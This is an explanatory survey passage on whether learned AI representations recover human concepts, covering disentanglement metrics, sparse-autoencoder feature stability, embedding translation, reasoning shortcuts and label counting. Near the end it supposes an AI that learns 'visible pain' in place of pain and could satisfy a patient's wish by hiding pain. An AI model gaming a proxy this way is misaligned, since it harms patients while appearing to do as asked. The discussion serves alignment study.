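The hospital example shows how far the scores can disagree. Pain $P$ and sedation $S$ are independent and have the same variance, so the correlation between $P$ and $P+S$ is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The correlation between $S$ and $P-S$ has the same size. The pair $(P+S,\;P-S)$ therefore has an MCC of 0.71 but a linear $R^2$ of 1, because half the sum of the coordinates is $P$ and half their difference is $S$. Its disentanglement is 0, because each coordinate is equally useful for predicting both latents.

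| Recovered latent | MCC | Linear $R^2$ | Bits still unknown about $(P,S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3-P,\;S)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(P^3,\;S)$ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0 |
| $(P+S,\;P-S)$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| $4S+P$ alone | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $S$ alone | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

The comfort scale $3-P$ in the first row gets a perfect result on every score, so none of them would reveal that the scale is reversed. The last two rows have only one coordinate to pair, so the MCC ignores the unpaired latent. It gives a perfect score to a latent that contains no information about pain. Linear $R^2$ is the same for both rows, although $4S+P$ determines pain exactly.

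### When the scores themselves mislead

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores on artificial representations built to have a known relation to the true latents, so any error came from the score rather than from training.

The MCC gave high scores to mixed representations when the true latents were correlated. Suppose the recovered pair is $(2P+S,\;P+2S)$, where $P$ is pain and $S$ is sedation. Its MCC is 0.89 if pain and sedation are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. The score rises even though the mixing is unchanged, because a mixture of two highly correlated variables is close to either one. On a real ward, where pain and sedation are probably correlated, an MCC of 0.99 would be weak evidence that an AI had separated them.

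The MCC can also be high for noise. With many coordinates and few samples, some coordinate will correlate with each latent by chance. When Joshi and colleagues tested random numbers, with half as many coordinates as samples, the MCC was 0.83, while linear $R^2$ stayed near zero. They recommend scoring a random representation of the same size for comparison.

Errors in the other direction occur when several coordinates together represent one latent, as the sine and cosine of an angle do. The MCC can use only one coordinate per latent, so it fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to about 0.65 with ten, although the representation had lost no information. The disentanglement score handled this case well but failed on a linearly mixed representation, where it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of latents.

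Conditional entropy is hard to estimate for latents with many dimensions. One method is to train a probe to predict the true values and measure its average log loss. The expected loss can't be lower than the conditional entropy, so this gives an upper bound, which can be very loose if the probe is weak. With a linear probe, for example, most of the uncertainty about pain would appear to remain given $4S+P$. So in practice the estimate is unaffected only by relabelings that the probe can undo.

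These estimates are more reliable for comparisons than as absolute numbers. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on robot control, estimated the redundancy of five sets of training demonstrations using two versions of a linear probe and a nearest-neighbor method. The three methods gave different magnitudes but ranked the sets in the same order. Checking the bounds in the natural-latent theorems requires actual numbers of bits, not just a ranking. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a latent in a trained network satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

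### Training the same feature finder twice

Repeated training has been studied most in *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which researchers use to look for meaningful parts in a network's activations. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the sum. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept.

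Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 33,000 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one, making the paired directions as similar as possible, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

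Only 42% of the features were shared between the two SAEs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

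The cosine threshold of 0.7 allows two matching features to be about 45 degrees apart. If pain and sedation had perpendicular directions, a feature for an equal mixture of the two would have a cosine of 0.707 with each, and would just pass as a match for pain. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never this close, so a match shows that the features are related, though they may represent different concepts.

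The result also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose used a recent type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. An older type that only penalizes activity gave more overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the tradeoff between stability and explained variance on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other training runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the older type, 81% of features were stable and the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, while in TopK 52% were stable and the SAE explained 89%.

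These figures for TopK come from 96 SAEs trained on the same data. About 10% of the features were unstable, and with longer training the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features were noise. Individually, these features almost never reappeared in other runs, but together they filled nearly the same region of the activation space in every run. We would expect this if each run found different axes within a shared subspace. To check that this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that different choices of axes can produce unstable features, but not that they account for all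 the unstable features in real models.

The stable features therefore support agreement up to order and scale, within the threshold's tolerance. The unstable features support only the weaker claim that a block of latents can be recovered, but not the individual coordinates within it. Neither result compares the features with a person's concepts, because all the SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same network.

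Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some stable features changed the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But they averaged the effect over ordinary text, and unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones. Such an average can miss a rare state that matters a great deal to the patient, so this result isn't enough reason to ignore unstable features.

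Good performance is also no evidence that two runs found the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, TopK-style SAEs with 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did. By the same test of shared features, the overlap with the reference was:

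| Training tokens | Both pairings choose the same partner | Cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The middle column shows why a pairing alone is weak evidence that two features represent the same thing. In another SAE from the study, both pairings matched a feature for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code.

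High-scoring automatic explanations don't show that SAE features will recur after retraining, either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, yet a language model could still write explanations that scored well.

### Translating between whole embedding spaces

Comparisons of whole spaces are much more encouraging. A text embedding model turns a passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two models usually give the same passage quite different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, vec2vec, to turn one model's vectors into another's, using training data that included no passage embedded by both models.

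For each pair of models, the translator saw vectors for a million passages from one and a million different passages from the other. Its training had three main parts:

1. A second network tried to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learned to fool it.
2. A vector translated into the other space and back had to return to its starting point.
3. The translator had to preserve the similarities between passages.

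The test used 65,536 passages, in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, the researchers checked whether the nearest real vector in the target space, among those in the batch, came from the same passage. Three of the five models were so similar that matching between them worked almost perfectly without translation, which leaves 14 informative combinations of source and target. In these, the nearest vector came from the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with once in 8,192 tries for random guessing. Training was unstable, and the researchers reported the best of several attempts.

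*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler translator is enough. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, and then fits a linear map that it keeps close to a rotation or reflection. With 60,000 passages and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, it ranked the right passage first at least 96% of the time for every pair of models. The spaces therefore agree approximately up to a rotation or reflection, which is a special case of the affine class.

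Surprisingly, both methods can recover the rotation from unpaired data. If the embeddings followed a standard Gaussian distribution, every rotation would fit the two sets of vectors equally well, and neither method could have identified the right one. Their success shows that the distribution of embeddings is asymmetric enough to determine the rotation.

The agreement is weaker for closely related texts. Jha and colleagues trained the vec2vec translators on Wikipedia passages. When they tested the translators on 8,192 hospital records, the right record ranked first between 1% and 60% of the time across the same 14 combinations, and at most 14% of the time in nine of them. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 84% on Wikipedia to 1% on the records, but the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct vectors fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. This is probably because hospital records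 resemble each other, so a translation can be close to the right record but closer to many wrong ones. A patient's wish may depend on differences this fine. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, was also poor for most pairs.

These results are consistent with the ones on SAEs, because two spaces can match up to a simple map even when all their individual features differ. Suppose two networks represent pain and sedation in the same plane, but one has the features $P$ and $S$ while the other has $(P+S)/\sqrt2$ and $(P-S)/\sqrt2$. A single orthogonal map takes every patient's position in one network to the same patient's position in the other, so the test of whole spaces gives a perfect result. But no feature in one network means the same as any feature in the other.

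### Looking for known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features match concepts that a person would recognize. They used a grammar that generates English sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The grammar let them control how often two properties occurred together, for instance by making most of the science sentences positive. They then trained several types of SAE on the activations of two language models processing these sentences, and compared the features with the known properties.

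The best single features fell well short of an MCC of 1. Simple probes trained on the correct labels did much better, so labels are the better way to find a concept when researchers know which one they want. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between two properties rose above about 0.5.

The problem in the DCI-ES scores was low completeness. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and probes kept improving until they could use at least ten of them. This supports recovery up to an invertible linear map, but not recovery of each concept by its own feature.

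High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by *steering*: they raised one feature to five times its usual maximum and used probes on the network's last layer to see which concepts changed. They measured selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in all the others. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.62, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. A few features were far more selective, with values above 1.

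The side effects were predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, their combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features therefore didn't interfere with each other, but each still affected concepts it wasn't supposed to. These experiments cover only four concepts in artificial sentences. If the same pattern held in a hospital's AI, turning down its pain feature could also change its estimate of sedation, even if the pain feature had passed every correlational test.

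## Removing the ambiguities that matter

More data of the same kind won't remove an ambiguity that a theorem leaves open. If the ambiguity fails the harmlessness test, someone has to add information, such as labels, comparisons or interventions, that connects the recovered latent to the person. How much they need to add depends on the ambiguity.

### What removes each ambiguity

Suppose an AI has recovered pain $P$ and sedation $S$, but we don't know which coordinate is which. One labeled example resolves this, as long as the patient's levels of pain and sedation differ. For instance, if a nurse says that a patient with coordinates 3 and 0 is in severe pain but wide awake, the first coordinate is pain.

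To remove a sign flip, we need one ordered pair of patients, where we know the first is in more pain than the second.

A warped scale has its levels in the right order but at the wrong distances, so correcting it takes several graded comparisons, which show how much worse one level is than another. The gambles from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can supply these. No pain and severe pain are the two extremes, and each of the two levels in between requires finding one probability. Each yes-or-no answer about a gamble can halve the range of possible probabilities, so seven answers can narrow it to less than one percentage point, and fourteen are enough for both levels.

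Mixing can be removed by interventions that change one latent at a time. Suppose the recovered pair is $(P+S,\;P-S)$, where $P$ is pain and $S$ is sedation. If a nerve block, which numbs one part of the body, lowers pain by one level without changing sedation, both coordinates fall by 1. If sedation falls by one level with no change in pain, the first coordinate falls by 1 and the second rises by 1. These two responses determine the mixing matrix, and inverting it shows that pain is half the sum of the coordinates. For $n$ latents under an affine map, $n$ separate changes and one labeled starting state are enough. Labels alone can also work, but not if pain and sedation always rise and fall together in the labeled patients. If the mixing is nonlinear, the responses vary from state to state, and one set of interventions is not enough.

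If the relabeling is arbitrary, learning what one value means tells us almost nothing about the others. We therefore need labels for all but one of the states, since the last follows by elimination. In the hospital example, that means labeling 15 of the 16 states.

### Counting the bits

The base-2 logarithm of the number of possible relabelings gives the information needed to pick out the right one. For the three counts in the hospital example, this is

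$$\begin{aligned}\log_2 8&=3,\\ \log_2 1{,}152&=\log_2 2+2\log_2 24\approx1+2(4.58)\approx10.2,\\ \log_2 16!&=\log_2 2+\log_2 3+\dots+\log_2 16\approx44.3.\end{aligned}$$

Both totals include one bit for the order of the two coordinates. The 3-bit total adds one bit per scale for its direction, and the 10.2-bit total adds 4.58 bits per scale for the order of its levels.

If a patient cares only about pain, the AI has less to learn, because some of the relabelings are harmless. With 8 relabelings, it has to learn only which coordinate is pain and which end means more pain, which takes 2 bits. With 1,152, it has to learn which coordinate is pain and the order of its four levels, which leaves 48 possibilities. With $16!$, it has to sort the sixteen states into four groups of four, one for each pain level, which can be done in $16!/(4!)^4=63{,}063{,}000$ ways.

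| Possible relabelings | Bits to remove all ambiguity | Bits if only pain matters | Fully labeled patients needed to remove all ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,152 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| $16!$ | 44.3 | 25.9 | 15 |

The last column assumes that someone chooses the patients well and gives both true levels for each. In the first row, one patient with recovered coordinates 0 and 1 is enough to identify the correct relabeling, because each of the eight relabelings implies a different pair of true levels. A patient with coordinates 0 and 0 would not determine the order of the coordinates.

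Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove general limits on how many labels a learner needs to find the right mapping. If there are $k$ wrong one-to-one mappings and each label can take $r$ values, the learner needs at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels. Labeling every position on which the candidate mappings disagree is always enough. In their example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are that the first and last digits add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight mappings satisfy these rules, and two labels are enough to find the right one if one is for an outer output and the other is for a middle output. Labeling both outer outputs would be redundant, because each determines the other.

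The lower limit for the sixteen states is 12 labels, but even 14 aren't enough, because the last two states could still be swapped.

It can also be hard to tell whether any ambiguity remains. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which no two can trade places, but all three can rotate, each taking the next one's place. Checking only for swaps would miss this ambiguity. They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows exactly one mapping is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

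### When a person can pass on a name

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask when a person can transfer one of their own words to a machine's variable. They imagine a person with a knob for each concept the person has. The person turns the pain knob, watches the machine's variables, and names the one that responds "pain".

Let $H_1,H_2,\dots$ be the person's concepts and $M_j$ a variable in the machine. The name transfers if

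$$M_j=\mu_j\bigl(H_{\pi(j)},N_j\bigr),$$

where $\pi(j)$ says which concept the variable depends on and $N_j$ is independent noise. This sets two conditions:

1. The variable depends on only one human concept, so it doesn't change when the person turns any other knob.
2. The average value of the variable always rises, or always falls, as the person turns the right knob up.

The total $P+S$ fails the first condition. A scale with jumbled pain levels meets the first but fails the second, because the person could not predict what the next turn of the knob would do. $P^3$ and the comfort scale $3-P$ meet both conditions. A person who turns the knob can also see that the comfort scale runs backwards, but someone who only hears that the variable is "about pain" could still set an AI to lower it, which would increase pain. The conditions don't determine the spacing of the levels, which matters for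 gambles.

The account also covers blocks of variables. A machine might store an object's position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks of it as left-right and up-down. Marconato and colleagues allow a name to apply to the whole block if the person can anticipate how the block will respond. This depends on the person's abilities, so they suggest testing it with user studies. The number $4S+P$ contains pain and sedation as a block, but few people would find it easy to follow how it changes.

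Meeting the two conditions greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a person has $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts. Translating the machine's variables into these concepts may take up to $2^\ell$ labeled examples if the variables mix the concepts, but only about $\ell$ if each variable matches one concept. For 20 concepts, that is about a million examples compared with about 20.

A model whose variables have the right names can still make wrong predictions. In one of the paper's examples, a person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its color. A machine has correctly named variables for heating and color but no causal link between them, so it predicts that heating the metal won't change its color.

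*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of account. It defines a model as interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from the model's translated concepts, would reach the same conclusion as the model, once that conclusion is also translated. The paper also shows that a model can pass this test even if its concepts are misnamed.

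In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model uses Latin names for its concepts and has to say whether a digit is even. Its concept "unum" (one) responds to pictures of zero, and "nulla" (none) responds to pictures of one. Shown a zero, the model activates "unum" and answers "par" (even). If we translate "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the model and an English speaker agree at every step, but anyone who relied on the usual Latin meanings would misread the model. Barbiero and colleagues describe two remedies. Developers can fix the translation before training, or they can probe the model afterwards to find out what each concept responds to and rename it.

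### Models that solve a task with the wrong concepts

Researchers call such errors *reasoning shortcuts* and have studied them mostly in *neurosymbolic* systems, in which a neural network recognizes concepts and logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. Developers usually train the system on the final answers alone and hope that the network learns the intended concepts.

In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The car can follow this rule perfectly even if its "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians and its "pedestrian" concept misses them. The confusion is harmless for this task, but if the car later gets a second rule allowing it to proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it could drive into someone.

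Changing the task can sometimes remove the shortcut without concept labels. Suppose a network learns to add two digits, and the training data include two pictures of a 5 with the answer 10. If the network treats both pictures alike, it has to classify each as 5. That can settle other digits too, because if a 5 is then paired with a 4 and the answer is 9, the network has to classify the other picture as 4.

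*Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a task whose answers leave more room for error. A network is shown playing cards, each worth its rank multiplied by a number for its suit. The 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6, so the network can confuse them without getting the answer wrong. Five training runs reached the same accuracy on the task but very different accuracies in identifying the cards. In a version where every card had a different value, these shortcuts did not occur.

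Comparing several runs is a useful check for shortcuts when there are no concept labels. If only the right concepts could solve the task, all successful runs would agree on them, so disagreement shows that there are shortcuts. There may still be shortcuts when the runs agree.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested how few labels are enough to rule out wrong readings of the data. In their first task, MNIST-EvenOdd, a system sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. The training data contain a limited set of combinations, so many wrong readings of the digits also produce the right sums. They labeled one image of each digit and used it as a *prototype*. The network learns to place each new image near the prototype it most resembles, while also getting the sums right.

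They compared this with other remedies in three neurosymbolic systems. The F1 scores below measure digit recognition, range from 0 to 1, and fall with both misses and false alarms.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Make the network reconstruct the images | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reward it for using many different concepts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
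| Label every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three of these together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretrain on one labeled image per digit and altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Use one labeled image per digit as a prototype | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

One label for each of the ten digits worked much better than labeling every example of two digits. The pretrained systems had the same ten labels but did much worse than the systems with prototypes, so how training uses the labels also matters.

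A second task, Kand-Logic, uses three shapes and three colors. DeepProbLog's score rose from 0.25 to 0.94 with one labeled example of each shape and color. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none. The method requires examples of at least two of the three concepts in each group, so the system could in principle have worked out the missing names by elimination. Its low scores show that real training may need more labels than a count of bits implies, because that count assumes an ideal learner.

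The results were much weaker on real driving scenes. The researchers labeled 126 images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as the reasons for stopping. DeepProbLog's F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and it varied by about 0.15 between runs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theoretical argument for using one label per concept assumes that the network already places examples of the same concept close together, which is probably a much better assumption for handwritten digits than for traffic.

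The newest results, from September 2026, also use one labeled image per concept. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, list possible sets of concepts that would explain each answer, and give more weight to those that match the prototypes. They compared this with an older method that searches the possible explanations without any labeled images:

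| Task | What the score measures | No labeled images | One per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Digits read correctly | 27% | 96% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Sums correct on new combinations | 5% | 93% |
| Visual Sudoku | Digits read correctly | 32% | 99% |
| Visual Sudoku | Boards judged correctly | 76% | 90% |

In Visual Sudoku, the system sees a four-by-four board of handwritten digits and learns only whether the board is valid. A valid board stays valid if we exchange digits consistently, so all 24 relabelings of the four digits fit the answers equally well. A random relabeling would get 25% of the digits right on average, not far below the older method's 32%. More boards can't provide the 4.58 bits needed to pick out the correct relabeling, but one labeled image of each digit does.

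The method also depends on keeping several possible explanations for each board. When Galván-López and colleagues kept only one, digit accuracy fell to 73%, and the F1 score for judging boards fell from 88% to 3%. Removing the prototypes lowered the F1 score less, to 32%. That version still read 90% of the digits correctly. It could not have learned to do this from the boards alone, so its training probably still used the labels in some way.

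As Marconato and colleagues note in their survey, finding remedies that work well without much labeling is still an open problem.

### Labels that fix the wrong variable

In these experiments, the labels were correct. A picture of a 7 shows everything that makes it a 7, so the person labeling it can see what the label describes. Labelers often can't see what people value, as the pointers problem makes clear. A patient cares about the pain itself, but a nurse labeling that pain can only go by its outward signs.

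Suppose an AI has one variable for pain, $P$, and another for visible pain, $V$, the level a careful observer would infer from the patient's face and behavior. The two differ in one patient in a hundred, for example because of paralysis. If a nurse labels 15 patients chosen at random, there is an 86% chance that $P$ and $V$ agree in all of them. In that case, the labels may determine the order and direction of the scale, but they can't show whether the word "pain" refers to $P$ or $V$.

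Labeling more patients makes matters worse. Among 1,000 patients, about ten will have pain that doesn't show, and the nurse will mislabel all ten. The labels then match $V$ every time and $P$ only 99% of the time, so a learner that picks the best match will choose visible pain. An AI that acts on this choice could satisfy the wish by hiding the patient's pain.

Name transfer has the same weakness. In Marconato, Passerini and Teso's model, the person and the machine both compute their concepts from what they observe. A machine variable could therefore match the person's concept perfectly and still match only an impression of the pain. The knobs would avoid this if they changed the pain itself, but someone would then need a way to change pain and to know that it had changed.

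We could ask people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of labeling outcomes. *The Pointers Problem* finds that this would work only for people with accurate models of the world and unlimited time to think. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and their models of the world may not include some actions. A premodern thinker, for instance, could not have ranked options involving genetic engineering.

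### Whether a few words are enough

Supporters of natural latents can reply that people teach each other words despite these ambiguities. With only 20 yes-or-no observables, there are about a million possible observations, and a word could apply to any subset of them. Singling out one subset would take about a million labeled examples. Babies need only a handful, so Wentworth and Lorell think babies start with a short list of likely meanings.

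A new word can be learned from fewer examples when the list of concepts it could mean is short. Suppose the list contains a million unrelated concepts, each applying to one thing in a thousand. After one example of the word, about a thousand wrong candidates remain. After two examples about one remains, and after three there is probably none. If everyday concepts are built from natural latents, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts, a person and an AI that make the same predictions may have much the same list, and a few words would be enough to connect their concepts.

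The experiments with prototypes partly support this reply. One image per digit was enough when the digits were distinct and easy to group, but 126 labeled driving scenes were not enough for 21 less distinct concepts. The short list also has to separate the right concepts. With only the two original hospital records, pain and sedation appear on the list only as a pair, so the word "pain" has no entry of its own until we add the pain chart. A few labels can then determine the order of the pain levels.

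The calculation above assumes that the candidates are unrelated, but the dangerous ones are closely related. Three random examples almost certainly rule out an unrelated concept, while visible pain has a 97% chance of still fitting as well as pain does. Naturalness may even favor visible pain, because it shows in both the patient's face and the nurse's notes and so is redundant across them, whereas hidden pain shows in neither. The list could then include visible pain and leave out pain itself, which the patient minds whether or not it shows.

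A defender could answer that people don't use the word "pain" to mean visible pain. A nurse who learns that a paralyzed patient was in agony will withdraw the earlier label of "no pain". The AI could therefore assume that "pain" means $P$ and that nurses miss pain when it doesn't show. This assumption is sensible, but it predicts the same labels as the assumption that "pain" means $V$, so the AI can't tell from the nurse's original labels which is right, however many it has.

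A patient's correction can supply the missing bit because it comes from a different source than the nurse's labels. If a patient was conscious but paralyzed during an operation and later reports severe pain, the report fits $P$ and contradicts $V$. One such report could be enough, as long as the AI gives it more weight than the nurse's label for the same patient. Someone has to decide on that weight, since patients can also misremember. For a patient who never recovers the ability to speak, the AI has to rely on what it has learned from patients who could report their pain.
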